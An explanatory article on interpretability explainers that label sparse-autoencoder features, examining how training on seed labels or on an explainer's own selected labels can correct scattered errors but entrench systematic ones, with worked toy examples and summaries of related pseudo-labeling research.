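# Can interpretability tools trained on their own outputs entrench their own mistakes?

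## How an interpretability tool comes to train on its own output

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained machine-learning model represent. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work now uses tools that describe part of a model's internal state in English. Most of these tools are language models too. Researchers have begun to train some of them on descriptions that other language models wrote, and in a few cases on descriptions from an earlier stage of the same tool. This training can correct a tool's mistakes or entrench them, depending on the kind of mistake.

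### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, and in a fairly small model it contains about four thousand numbers. The model whose activations a researcher wants to understand is called the target model.

Single entries in the list are hard to interpret. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains in a plain-language account of its research that each concept involves many neurons (the network's individual units) and each neuron is involved in many concepts. Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are directions in the space of possible activations that they treat as single units of meaning. A feature is active, strongly or weakly, when the target model's activation has a component along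 that direction.

The usual instrument for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers. Given an activation $x$, the first layer (the encoder) computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature $i$. The second (the decoder) tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

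Here $b$ is a constant offset. Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$, while a penalty on the strengths keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Nobody specifies which features the network should find, and the features it learns have index numbers instead of names.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The now-famous feature 31,164,353 has its strongest activations almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers artificially increased this feature's activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

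The same feature also responds, more weakly, to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and various monuments. A critical commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to the name because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. This can be true even if the strongest activations are about the bridge, since weak activations may far outnumber strong ones. In that case, "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the strongest activations, and anyone who applies the name to all of them will misread most of the texts in which the feature is active.

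### How a feature gets its label

A label is a short written description of what a feature responds to. The practice of having a language model write labels goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which studied single neurons. GPT-4 received text excerpts in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active, along with how strongly it responded at each token, and wrote a short explanation. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

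The OpenAI team did this for all 307,200 neurons. The company reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, that a little over 1,000 reached 0.8, and that GPT-4 did worse at the task than people. One member of the team noticed early on that the explanations tended to be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested them more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

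Sparse autoencoders gave the method better features to label, and far more of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built and released the standard pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the target model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, forty short passages with the activating tokens marked, and it wrote a label. They estimated that labeling costs $200 per million features, and that checking the labels by asking a model to use each one to pick out activating passages would cost nearly $5,900 per million.

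The choice of the forty passages strongly affects the labels. Paulo and colleagues found that if all the passages come from the feature's strongest activations, the labels are specific but miss the weaker cases, as with the bridge. If the passages come from the whole range, the labels can become too vague to be useful. Either choice pushes thousands of labels in the same direction before the labeling model starts writing them.

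The output of such pipelines accumulates on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features. A typical entry, for feature 1106 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, reads "instances of the word 'description' or its variations". GPT-4o-mini wrote it, and a bot triggered the request, according to a note on the page.

### From labels to training data

Once many features have labels, an obvious next step is to train a model on those labels. One reason is scale, since the pipeline has to gather passages for every feature and each new target model brings millions of new features. The other is that a language model can take a feature's vector (the list of numbers that gives its direction) as direct input, without any passages.

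In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can often explain its own features without any training. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced its internal state at "X" with a feature's vector. The answers depended heavily on the vector's size. Explanations contradicted one another when the vector was too small and became generic when it was too large. The method also favored meaning over spelling. For a feature active on words that begin with "Char", the model produced phrases about gifts, apparently because it associated the feature with "charity".

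Training makes direct reading much more reliable. An explainer is a model trained to write explanations of features or activations. Researchers currently train explainers in three ways.

An explainer can be trained to imitate existing labels. Given a feature's vector, it learns to produce the label that an earlier pipeline gave that feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with Neuronpedia's labels, which they treated as ground truth.

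An explainer can be trained on its own best-scoring labels. It first learns by imitation, then writes several candidate labels for each new feature. A scorer ranks the candidates, and further training favors the top-ranked label over a weaker one. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used two such rounds and scored the labels using the target model's own activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. The first model earns a reward when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. By November 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had reused this method on another model.

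Imitation alone is an open loop, because the explainer's output doesn't affect its later training. The mistakes it inherits are those of the model that wrote its labels. The other two methods are closed loops, because what the explainer writes in one step affects what it learns in the next. The loop is especially tight in natural language autoencoders, where the reconstruction model learns from the explainer's text and is then used to grade the explainer.

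Explainers in both closed loops also inherit traits from other models, because they learn by imitating seed labels before they train on their own output. He et al. used Neuronpedia labels from GPT-4o-mini, and Fraser-Taliente et al. used text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Those summaries were short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the explainer still wrote in that style at the end of its training. This formatting habit is harmless, but it shows that traits from the seed labels can persist through all later training.

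### One wrong label, two rounds

In older research on image classifiers, a pseudo-label is a label that a model produces and that training then treats as correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe how a network that trains on its own wrong predictions can grow more confident in them and come to resist correction, which they call confirmation bias.

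The same thing could happen to an explainer. Suppose a target model has a feature that is active only on the word "shall". Its strongest activations come from statutes, leases and contracts, so the labeling model receives forty legal passages and writes "legal text". That label is wrong, because the feature is active on "Shall we dance?" and inactive on a court ruling that never uses the word.

Suppose the labeling model has also given the label "legal text" to the neighboring features for "hereby", "thereof" and "pursuant". This is a systematic error, meaning a wrong label that recurs across similar features. An explainer can therefore learn the rule that vectors in this region get the label "legal text".

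Suppose a feature for names of rivers was labeled "cooking instructions" because a few recipes got into its sample, while the features for lakes and mountains have sensible labels. This is a scattered error, meaning that nothing in the feature's vector predicts it. An explainer trained on these labels will write something about geography for the river feature unless it has memorized that particular pair. Imitation alone can therefore correct scattered errors, and an explainer can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result. Text written from its explainer's labels activated the intended feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for text written from the training labels.

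An interpretability tool trains on its own output when its explainer is retrained on the labels that score best. Suppose that in round one the explainer writes eight candidate labels for a feature that activates on the word "shall". Seven are versions of "legal text" and one is "the word 'shall'". For each candidate, the scorer has a language model write matching passages, runs them through the target model, and checks whether the feature activates. A passage written to match "legal text" is quite likely to contain a clause like "the tenant shall pay", which activates the feature. The wrong label therefore scores about as well as the right one, and because seven of the eight candidates are wrong, a wrong one will probably win. Retraining on it makes the explainer more likely to write "legal text" again. In round two, all eight candidates are versions of "legal text", so the scorer can no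 longer choose the correct label.

A scorer of this kind rejects a wrong label if text written to match it doesn't activate the feature. He and colleagues give a real example, a feature active on the word "Hates" in film titles. One of the models behind Neuronpedia's labels had described it as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but text written to that description did not activate the feature. "Legal text" passes because legal prose is full of "shall". A stricter scorer that also counted legal passages in which the feature is inactive would give the label a lower score, but this would help only while the explainer still offered an alternative.

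What happens to "shall" need not show in the totals. Take 1,000 features, of which 50 belong to the family of legal-sounding words, and let the loop run as above (the numbers are made up):

| | Seed labels | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 160 | 70 | 30 |
| Errors in the "legal text" family | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| Labels that are right | 80% | 88.2% | 92% |

Accuracy rises by twelve points. But the ten features in the family that started with correct labels no longer have them, and the family now accounts for well over half of all errors, up from a fifth.

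From here on, entrenchment means that a mistake becomes more frequent or more confident over successive rounds while the loop's own score does not fall. The condition about the score goes beyond what Arazo and colleagues describe, and it matters more for explainers than for image classifiers. Researchers can count a classifier's errors on photographs that people have already labeled, but nobody knows the correct explanation for most features in a sparse autoencoder, so the loop's score may be the only measure available.

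Only an anchor can expose the "shall" mistake. An anchor is evidence about whether an explanation is right that doesn't come from the explainer or from any model that learned from the same source. For example, a person could take a lease, change every "shall" to "must", and see whether the feature stops activating. One measure that Li and colleagues use to grade explanations relies on a model trained on Neuronpedia labels, and the explainers it grades were trained on Neuronpedia labels too. If those labels confuse a word with the kind of document it appears in, the explainer and the grader may well make the same mistake.

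A loop of this kind can remove some mistakes and make others permanent. Its own score, and even its average accuracy, can rise in both cases. What happens to a given mistake depends on a series of choices the builder makes, starting with whose labels the explainer sees first.

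## Choosing the first labels

Anyone choosing seed labels knows in advance that many of them are wrong. The share of correct labels is a poor guide to how good the explainer will be. It matters more whether similar features have the same wrong label.

### The same accuracy, three outcomes

Suppose 1,000 features have vectors that fall into 100 clusters of ten. For simplicity, assume that one label is correct for all ten features in a cluster, and that 300 of the 1,000 seed labels are wrong. Researchers on this problem call the source of the labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. Suppose also that the student can't tell the features in a cluster apart, so it learns each cluster's most common label and gives it to all ten.

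If every cluster has three wrong labels, all different, the correct label gets seven votes and each wrong label gets one, so the student corrects all 300 errors.

If the wrong labels instead fill 30 whole clusters, with all ten features in each cluster sharing one wrong label, the student learns those labels and corrects none of them.

The student can also do worse than its teacher. If the 300 errors fall in 50 clusters, with six features in each sharing one wrong label, the wrong label outnumbers the right one six to four. The student then also gives the wrong label to the four features whose seed labels were right.

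| Where the 300 wrong labels are | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three in every cluster, all different | 70% | 100% |
| Ten in each of 30 clusters, identical | 70% | 70% |
| Six in each of 50 clusters, identical | 70% | 50% |

In real clusters, neighboring features often need different labels. The features for "shall" and "hereby" may have similar vectors, but a good label for each would name the specific word. A student that averages over the cluster would label both something like "legal vocabulary", removing correct detail along with the scattered errors. A student that can tell the ten features apart would keep the detail, but it could also memorize the errors.

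### When a student can correct its teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a student model outperforms the weaker teacher it learned from. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this happens for classifiers under certain conditions. They treated the teacher's mistakes as determined by the input rather than random, which fits labels from a language model better than the usual theory of random noise does.

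Their result depends on three assumptions. First, within each true class, the teacher is wrong less than half the time. Second, inputs with wrong labels have many neighbors with correct ones, which Lang and colleagues call expansion. (Neighbors might be paraphrases of each other, or inputs with similar vectors.) Third, the student mostly gives neighbors the same answer. Under these conditions, a student that copies a wrong label will also get many correctly labeled neighbors wrong, so copying the mistake raises its training error overall.

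For a student that always treats neighbors alike, the bound simplifies to

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with teacher} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate in the class and $c$ measures expansion. If $c$ is 1, any large group of correctly labeled inputs has neighbors among at least an equal share of the wrongly labeled ones. A student that disagrees with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is wrong then has an error rate of at most $\alpha/2$. If $c$ is 0, the bound allows the student to be wrong everywhere the teacher is, and also everywhere the two disagree. The clusters with ten identical wrong labels are in this position, since nothing near the errors is right.

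Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with a deliberately crude teacher, which labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier using SentenceBERT, a model that turns text into vectors according to meaning. In the worst of five training runs, the student's error rate on the negative reviews that the teacher had labeled was 4%, compared with the teacher's 11%. On the positive ones it was 35%, compared with the teacher's 33%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the theory correctly predicted which group's errors the student would reduce.

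The kind of student matters as well. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and would then match the teacher perfectly and correct none of the teacher's mistakes.

Other theoretical work makes a similar distinction. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's average prediction. Averaging cancels errors that vary between versions of the teacher but leaves those that every version would make. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that in linear regression, the student filters out the teacher's variable errors but is limited by whatever the teacher is structurally unable to capture. The student may even discard things it could otherwise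 have learned.

The student's gains over the teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in some simple networks, the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student gains nothing.

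*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives the example closest to the 300 wrong labels. It compares two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's expected error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the teachers' largest error is in a direction the student can represent. A student can't copy a mistake it can't represent, so a limited student is sometimes the better choice, provided it can still represent the truth.

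### Adapters that outscore their training labels

Pepper and colleagues trained a very limited student. They left the language model unchanged and trained only an adapter, which converts a feature's vector $h$ into $\alpha h + b$. Here $\alpha$ is a single number, unrelated to the error rate above, and $b$ is a vector that is the same for every feature. The adapter's output replaces "X" in a prompt like the one Kharlapenko and colleagues used, and training adjusts $\alpha$ and $b$ until the model tends to answer with the feature's existing label. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapter has 4,097 adjustable numbers.

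An adapter of this size has little capacity to memorize individual labels. The largest version tested, with 16.8 million adjustable numbers, did memorize them. Its loss (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the correct label text) was 0.64 on training labels and 1.74 on new ones. An adapter that memorizes its training labels also reproduces the scattered errors in them.

The 70% against 50% result comes from generation scoring, which checks whether text written to match a label activates the feature. Pepper and colleagues also used detection scoring, in which a judge model uses the label to pick out activating passages, and reported the results as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. All the results are for features that were not in the adapter's training data.

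| Target model and test | Training label | Label plus five paraphrases | Best adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, generation | 50.0% | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama 70B, detection | 0.673 | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| Llama 8B, generation | 36.6% | 41.1% | 46.1% |
| Llama 8B, detection | 0.722 | 0.712 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 9B, generation | 32.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |

The adapters clearly beat their training labels on generation. On detection they win at 70B and only tie at 8B.

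The adapter's score depends partly on how its labels were selected. For each feature, the adapter produced six candidate labels, one for each of six strengths at which the vector entered the prompt. Pepper and colleagues ran the test on all six, kept the winner and scored it again with a fresh random seed. Rescoring removes the advantage of a lucky first score, but the label was still selected using the target model's responses. Someone who uses the adapter without running the test should expect a lower score.

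The middle column of the table is the fairer comparison, because the original label there also gets six wordings and goes through the same selection. Rewording and selection alone recover about half of the adapter's advantage on generation for both Llama models, and all of it for Gemma. The rest of the advantage on Llama is real, though some of it may come from the greater variety of the adapter's labels, which move from generic to specific as the strength changes, whereas paraphrases all say roughly the same thing.

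The winning label was also selected separately for each test, and the two winners often differed. In one of the most extreme cases, the detection winner, "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology", scored 0.86 on detection and zero on generation. The generation winner for the same feature, "Windows operating system release history and timeline", scored 100% on generation and zero on detection. A model's two scores therefore don't describe a single set of labels that does well on both tests.

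The adapter is therefore "better than the labels" only in a fairly narrow sense. For an unfamiliar Llama feature, the best of the adapter's six attempts tends to do better on a chosen test than the best of six wordings of the original label. This is useful, and it is what we would expect if the adapter averages out scattered errors. But it is weak evidence about systematic errors, because a label like "legal text" for a feature that responds to "shall" can also pass a generation test.

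#### What the constant vector learns

The constant $b$ alone accounts for about 85% of the improvement in loss. Since $b$ is the same for every feature, it can't contain information about any particular one. Pepper and colleagues gave the adapters a vector of zeros to see what $b$ does contain. One adapter produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and another, trained on a different label set, produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". Both are generic labels in the style of the adapter's training set.

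They then converted all the training labels to capitals. The adapter nearly always wrote in capitals when the feature's vector was weak, and hardly ever when it was strong. Its best labels scored about as well as before (60.7%, compared with 61.8%).

Most of the fall in loss comes from learning what labels generally look like. The 85% is a share of loss, not accuracy, and the feature's own vector still has to supply the specifics. Anything the seed labels all have in common goes into the constant, and no amount of averaging removes it. Shared capitalization is harmless, but if the seed labels were all somewhat too broad, the model would learn to write labels that are too broad.

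One inherited habit, naming the current word, did cause trouble. Pepper and colleagues gave the model prompts like "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", where the answer depends on an unstated step (Plato), and had adapters describe the model's activations. An adapter trained on descriptions of encyclopedia topics named the unstated step in 91% of prompts, and one trained on feature labels did so in 66%. The second adapter often named the current word instead, probably because many feature labels are about single words.

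Repetition by itself doesn't make an error permanent. In one label set, 51 features shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of them, text written to this label activated the feature only 2% of the time. The adapter, which had not trained on that feature, produced the label "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which scored 100%. This is probably because sensible labels about event handling outnumbered the generic one among the features with the most similar vectors. Pepper and colleagues admit to cherry-picking this case, but they also found 30 features out of 4,541 in one set, and 87 out of 3,243 in another, for which every wording of the original label scored zero and at least one of the adapter's labels scored ten out of ten.

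### A grader that learned from the same labels

Li and colleagues also report explainers that scored higher than their training labels, but by a smaller margin. Two versions of their Llama explainer scored 45.1 and 45.6, against 43.3 for the Neuronpedia labels, each with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. As in OpenAI's neuron study, a model called the simulator predicts activations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, here multiplied by 100.

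This grader was trained on Neuronpedia labels, as the explainers were. It therefore learned what those labels tend to mean in practice, which may differ from what the words mean. Suppose Neuronpedia gives the label "legal text" to a dozen features that respond only to words like "shall" and "hereby". A simulator trained on those pairs learns to predict from this label high activation on these words and very little in between. The label then scores well on the "shall" feature, although a person reading it would expect activation throughout a legal document. An explainer trained on the same labels also writes "legal text", and a high score may mean only that the explainer and the simulator use the label in the same way, not that the label is accurate.

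Shared training could even make the explainer's labels score slightly higher than the originals. An explainer tends to write labels typical of its training set, which are also the kind the simulator was trained on most. An accurate original label might score worse simply because its phrasing is rare. The result doesn't show that this happened, but a gain of two points is small enough for such an effect to matter.

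The result isn't circular, since the real activations come from the target model and a label unrelated to the feature would fail. But closer agreement with the labels doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. According to a judge model, the explainer built on the chat version of Llama agreed with Neuronpedia at least as well as any other, yet it scored 42.7 with the simulator, slightly below the labels. Testing with a simulator trained on labels from an unrelated source would resolve much of the doubt.

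Li and colleagues report better evidence in an appendix. They had a person review 100 cases in which the judge model had given the explainer zero for similarity to the Neuronpedia label. The Neuronpedia label was at fault in 43.5% of cases, and the explainer was simply wrong in just over a quarter. The rest were mistakes by the judge or features that are active too rarely to describe. One feature, for example, is active on phrases like "rather than". Neuronpedia labels it as technical terms about computational processes, while the explainer correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts.

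This shows that a trained explainer does repair some bad labels, but the sample can't show how many it copied. If the explainer reproduces a wrong label, the match gets full marks, so it is not among the zero-scoring cases from which the sample was drawn. Finding copied errors would require examining cases where the explainer and the label agree.

### How many labels have to be right

The truth about features is hard to establish. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem where the truth is easy to establish, because their models explain their own behavior. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained it to state how its answer would change without the hint. Anyone can check the statement by removing the hint and rerunning the model.

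The training labels described the model as it was before training. Training changed its behavior somewhat, even though a second term in the objective held it near the original, so some of the labels became false. On new questions where the old and current behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its current behavior 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues use the term "introspective coupling" for explanations that follow the model's current behavior more closely than the behavior that produced the labels. They also found it in two other tasks, moral judgments of Reddit posts (82%) and refusals of requests (63%).

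To find out how many labels have to be right, the researchers regenerated them at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behavior and the rest were random wrong answers. Coupling held when at least about 70% of the labels agreed. At 60% or below, the explanations collapsed and matched neither the current nor the original behavior.

Simple vote-counting would not predict this. If 60% of labels are right and the rest are spread over several alternatives, the right answer is still far ahead, and a student that averaged perfectly would find it. In practice, training failed at a higher share of correct labels than this predicts. The threshold depends on the learning rate, though, and it appeared at five times the usual rate. At the usual rate, random labels did little damage even when few labels agreed, so the experiment could not distinguish good mixtures from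 bad ones. The model being labeled also kept changing.

In another set of runs, Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with ones describing the behavior of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two sets of labels agree on only 53% of examples. Llama's deviations follow from how it answers questions, so a student model could in principle learn them as a rule. Yet with every mixture, including one with only Llama's labels, Qwen's explanations matched its own current behavior better than they matched Llama's. Still, the match with Qwen's own behavior fell from 88% with its own labels to 69% with Llama's.

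The random-noise runs used the higher learning rate and the Llama runs used the normal one, so comparing them doesn't support the conclusion that random errors are worse than systematic ones, which would contradict everything above. More plausibly, Qwen had a second source of information, its own computation of the answer, which the explanation can draw on. When Guo and colleagues altered internal activations in ways that shifted the answer, the explanation shifted too (a correlation of 0.89).

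A feature explainer may have something similar to fall back on. Li and colleagues found that a model generally explains its own features better than other models do, so something in the vector may pull the explainer toward "shall" when its training label is "legal text". The strength of that pull is unknown. Coupling is also fragile in Guo and colleagues' experiments. It vanished without the term that holds behavior steady, and it did not appear when they trained only a small set of added weights. It also grew stronger at high learning rates, where behavior had drifted furthest from the labels, which is the opposite of what their account predicts. They acknowledge that their account of when coupling emerges is incomplete.

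### Comparing label sources before training

A builder choosing between two sources of seed labels can learn how each source's errors are grouped with little work. After finding a wrong label, they can check the labels of the nine features with the most similar vectors. In the example with three scattered errors per cluster, two of the nine are also wrong, in different ways. In the clusters with six identical errors, five of the nine share the same mistake, and in the fully wrong clusters all nine do. The error rate in a random sample wouldn't distinguish these three arrangements of the 300 wrong labels, because each gives about 30 errors per 100 checks.

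Using several labeling models helps only if they make different mistakes. Five models given the same forty legal passages for the "shall" feature would probably all produce the label "legal text". The passages should therefore include some that activate the feature only weakly and some legal prose in which it is inactive.

It may also help to keep the student unlike the teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes teachers that have learned a misleading association, similar to the one between "shall" and legal documents. When the association is equally common in the teacher's and the student's training data, the student's advantage grows as the two models become less similar. An explainer's teacher is the model that wrote its labels, so this advice is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that an explainer should resemble its target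 model.

If the neighbor checks show that one source is 65% right with scattered errors and another is 75% right with whole clusters wrong, the less accurate source is probably the better one to train on. An explainer that imitates it can end up well above 65% accuracy, while one trained on the other source stays at about 75% because it learns the clustered errors as rules.

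## Choosing which of the explainer's own labels to train on next

An explainer trained on seed labels can generate labels for millions of unlabeled features. Training on these labels takes little compute, but some of them are wrong, so the builder has to decide which to keep. The methods that need the least compute keep the labels the explainer is most confident in, or the ones it generates most often when it labels the same feature several times. Neither uses evidence from outside the explainer, unlike a scorer that runs the target model.

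### Why confidence rises for right and wrong labels alike

Arazo and colleagues trace pseudo-labeling to Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), which first trained an image classifier on labeled images and then fine-tuned it on unlabeled ones, using its own predictions as the labels. Many later versions add a probability threshold. The network predicts a class for every unlabeled image, and the builder keeps only the predictions above, say, 95% and retrains the network on those together with the true labels. The cycle then repeats with the retrained network's predictions.

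A classifier computes a score $z_j$ for each class $j$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1. Training on an image with the label $c$ raises $p_c$. If the scores could be adjusted directly, a training step of size $\eta$ would change them by

$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,(y_j - p_j)$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the class $c$ and 0 for every other class. The score of the labeled class goes up and all the others go down. If $c$ is the network's own top prediction, the step makes that prediction more probable. The true class doesn't appear in the formula.

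Suppose an explainer gives a feature the label "legal text" with probability 70% and "the word 'shall'" with probability 30%. One training step on its own top label, with $\eta = 1$, raises the probability of "legal text" to 81%. The step is the same whether or not the feature responds to legal text.

The increase comes from rounding 70% up to certainty. If the training target were the full prediction, 70% and 30%, then $y_j - p_j$ would be zero and nothing would change. Arazo and colleagues used such "soft" pseudo-labels, but they added a penalty for spreading probability over several classes, which also pushes predictions toward certainty.

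### Training on the majority of five labels

Suppose the builder has the explainer label each feature five times and trains on the label that gets the most votes. As in the earlier example, the features fall into 100 clusters, and the explainer can't tell the features in a cluster apart. In each cluster it only ever writes two labels, one right and one wrong. If it writes the wrong one with probability $q$, the wrong label wins the vote with probability

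$$q' = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five wrong votes. After retraining, the explainer writes the wrong label with probability $q'$, and the next round starts from that probability.

In 20 of the clusters the wrong label starts at 60%, and in the other 80 it starts at 40%.

| | Start | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
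| Wrong labels in the 20 clusters | 60% | 68% | 81% | 95% |
| Wrong labels in the 80 clusters | 40% | 32% | 19% | 5% |
| Right labels overall | 56% | 61% | 69% | 77% |
| Chance that two labels for one feature agree | 52% | 57% | 70% | 91% |

Average accuracy rises by 21 points, even as the labels in a fifth of the clusters become almost all wrong. With more rounds, average accuracy approaches 80% and stays there. Agreement, the only score this loop has, rises equally in the clusters that improve and those that get worse, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A builder who checked a random sample of labels by hand and planned to stop when accuracy fell would never stop, because average accuracy rises every round.

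If the builder uses a stricter rule and keeps a label only when at least four of the five votes agree, 79% of the labels kept in the 20 clusters are wrong after one round, instead of 68%. The stricter rule also speeds up the improvement in the other 80 clusters by the same amount.

More votes have a similar effect. With 25 votes instead of five, the wrong label goes from 60% to about 85% in one round. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the two-answer case. The chance that the vote comes out wrong is

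$$U = B + (1 - 2B)V$$

where $B$ is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $V$ is the chance that a sampled vote misses the most probable answer. In the 20 clusters $B$ is 1 and $V$ is 32%, which gives the 68% in the table. More votes shrink $V$ exponentially and leave $B$ alone. In the bad clusters $V$ is the only thing that lets the right label win, so shrinking it does harm. Wang and colleagues note that outside supervision is generally needed to detect a $B$ of 1, because a wrong answer with a large majority looks as reliable as a right one. Their own method addresses only $V$.

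The example assumes that the five votes are independent, that retraining reproduces the winning labels at exactly the rate at which they won, and that each cluster has only one wrong label. If the explainer instead gave three different wrong labels 20% of the time each and the right label 40% of the time, the right label would win most large votes, so voting removes scattered errors much as imitation does. The example also assumes that training on one cluster doesn't affect any other. This is false for real models, and experiments with language models show that this assumption matters a great deal.

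### Results from older pseudo-labeling experiments

Arazo and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the true labels of only 500 training images and treated the rest as unlabeled. They trained a 13-layer network on the labeled images for ten passes, then used its predictions at the end of each pass through the data as the pseudo-labels for the next. They compared this naive version with two changes: mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and a minimum of 16 truly labeled images in every batch of 100, which would otherwise contain about one.

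| Error on held-out images | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labeling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| Minimum of 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Training on the true labels alone, in a slightly different setup, gave an error of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. Naive pseudo-labeling therefore helped a network that was already fairly accurate and probably harmed one that wasn't. The network's average certainty on the images it got wrong also rose steeply during training, and both changes reduced that certainty. How well they worked depended on the network, though. With 500 labels, the combination that gave an error of 13.7% on the 13-layer network gave 29.5% on a different one.

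The quality of the early pseudo-labels seems to matter most. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) tested this by training a network to tell which of two interlocking crescents a point belongs to. After about 25 of 200 training iterations, the network corrected few of its remaining wrong pseudo-labels. Adding better pseudo-labels, made by grouping nearby points, for five passes through the data helped most at the very start and less the later it was done, averaged over 20 runs. On real images, the full method beat its baseline by an average of 7% across four datasets, but it changed several things at once, so the evidence about timing comes mainly from the toy data. For an explainer, this suggests using any hand-checked labels before the first round of self-training instead of saving them to fix mistakes later.

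#### Thresholds and over-used labels

A confidence threshold also changes the mix of labels. Suppose that of 100 features, 50 respond to kinds of document and 50 to single words, but the explainer labels 60 as kinds of document and 40 as single words. The explainer is usually more confident in the type of label it writes most, so suppose the threshold keeps 80% of the document labels and 50% of the word labels. The next training set then contains 48 document labels and 20 word labels, which raises the share of document labels from 60% to 71%. The retrained explainer will write document labels even more often and with more confidence.

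To prevent this, Arazo and colleagues added a term to their training objective that penalized the network when its average prediction favored some classes over others. With 500 labels, a weak version of this term combined with a strong push toward certainty produced an error of 84%, close to the 90% of random guessing. Strengthening this term alone reduced the error to 23%.

That fix relied on knowing that CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class. Nobody knows how many of a language model's features respond to legal text, so its explainer's labels can't be balanced the same way. A builder can still compare the mix of labels before and after selection. If "legal text" makes up 5% of the explainer's labels but 9% of those that pass the threshold, the "legal text" labels that passed are worth checking by hand.

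In *Combating Confirmation Bias*, Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained a model on a different task, matching entries in a Chinese database with entries for the same things in an English one, and counted its right and wrong pseudo-labels in every round. The model started with 30% of 15,000 known pairs and added any new pair whose entries it placed close enough together. The numbers of correct and wrong pairs both rose from round to round. Some errors could be caught without knowing the answers, because when an entry is matched to two others, at least one match must be wrong. Ding and colleagues removed these conflicts with a one-to-one rule and reduced the remaining errors by keeping only pairs on which independently trained models agreed. The one-to-one rule doesn't apply to feature labels, because two features can correctly share a label.

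### Language models trained on their own majority vote

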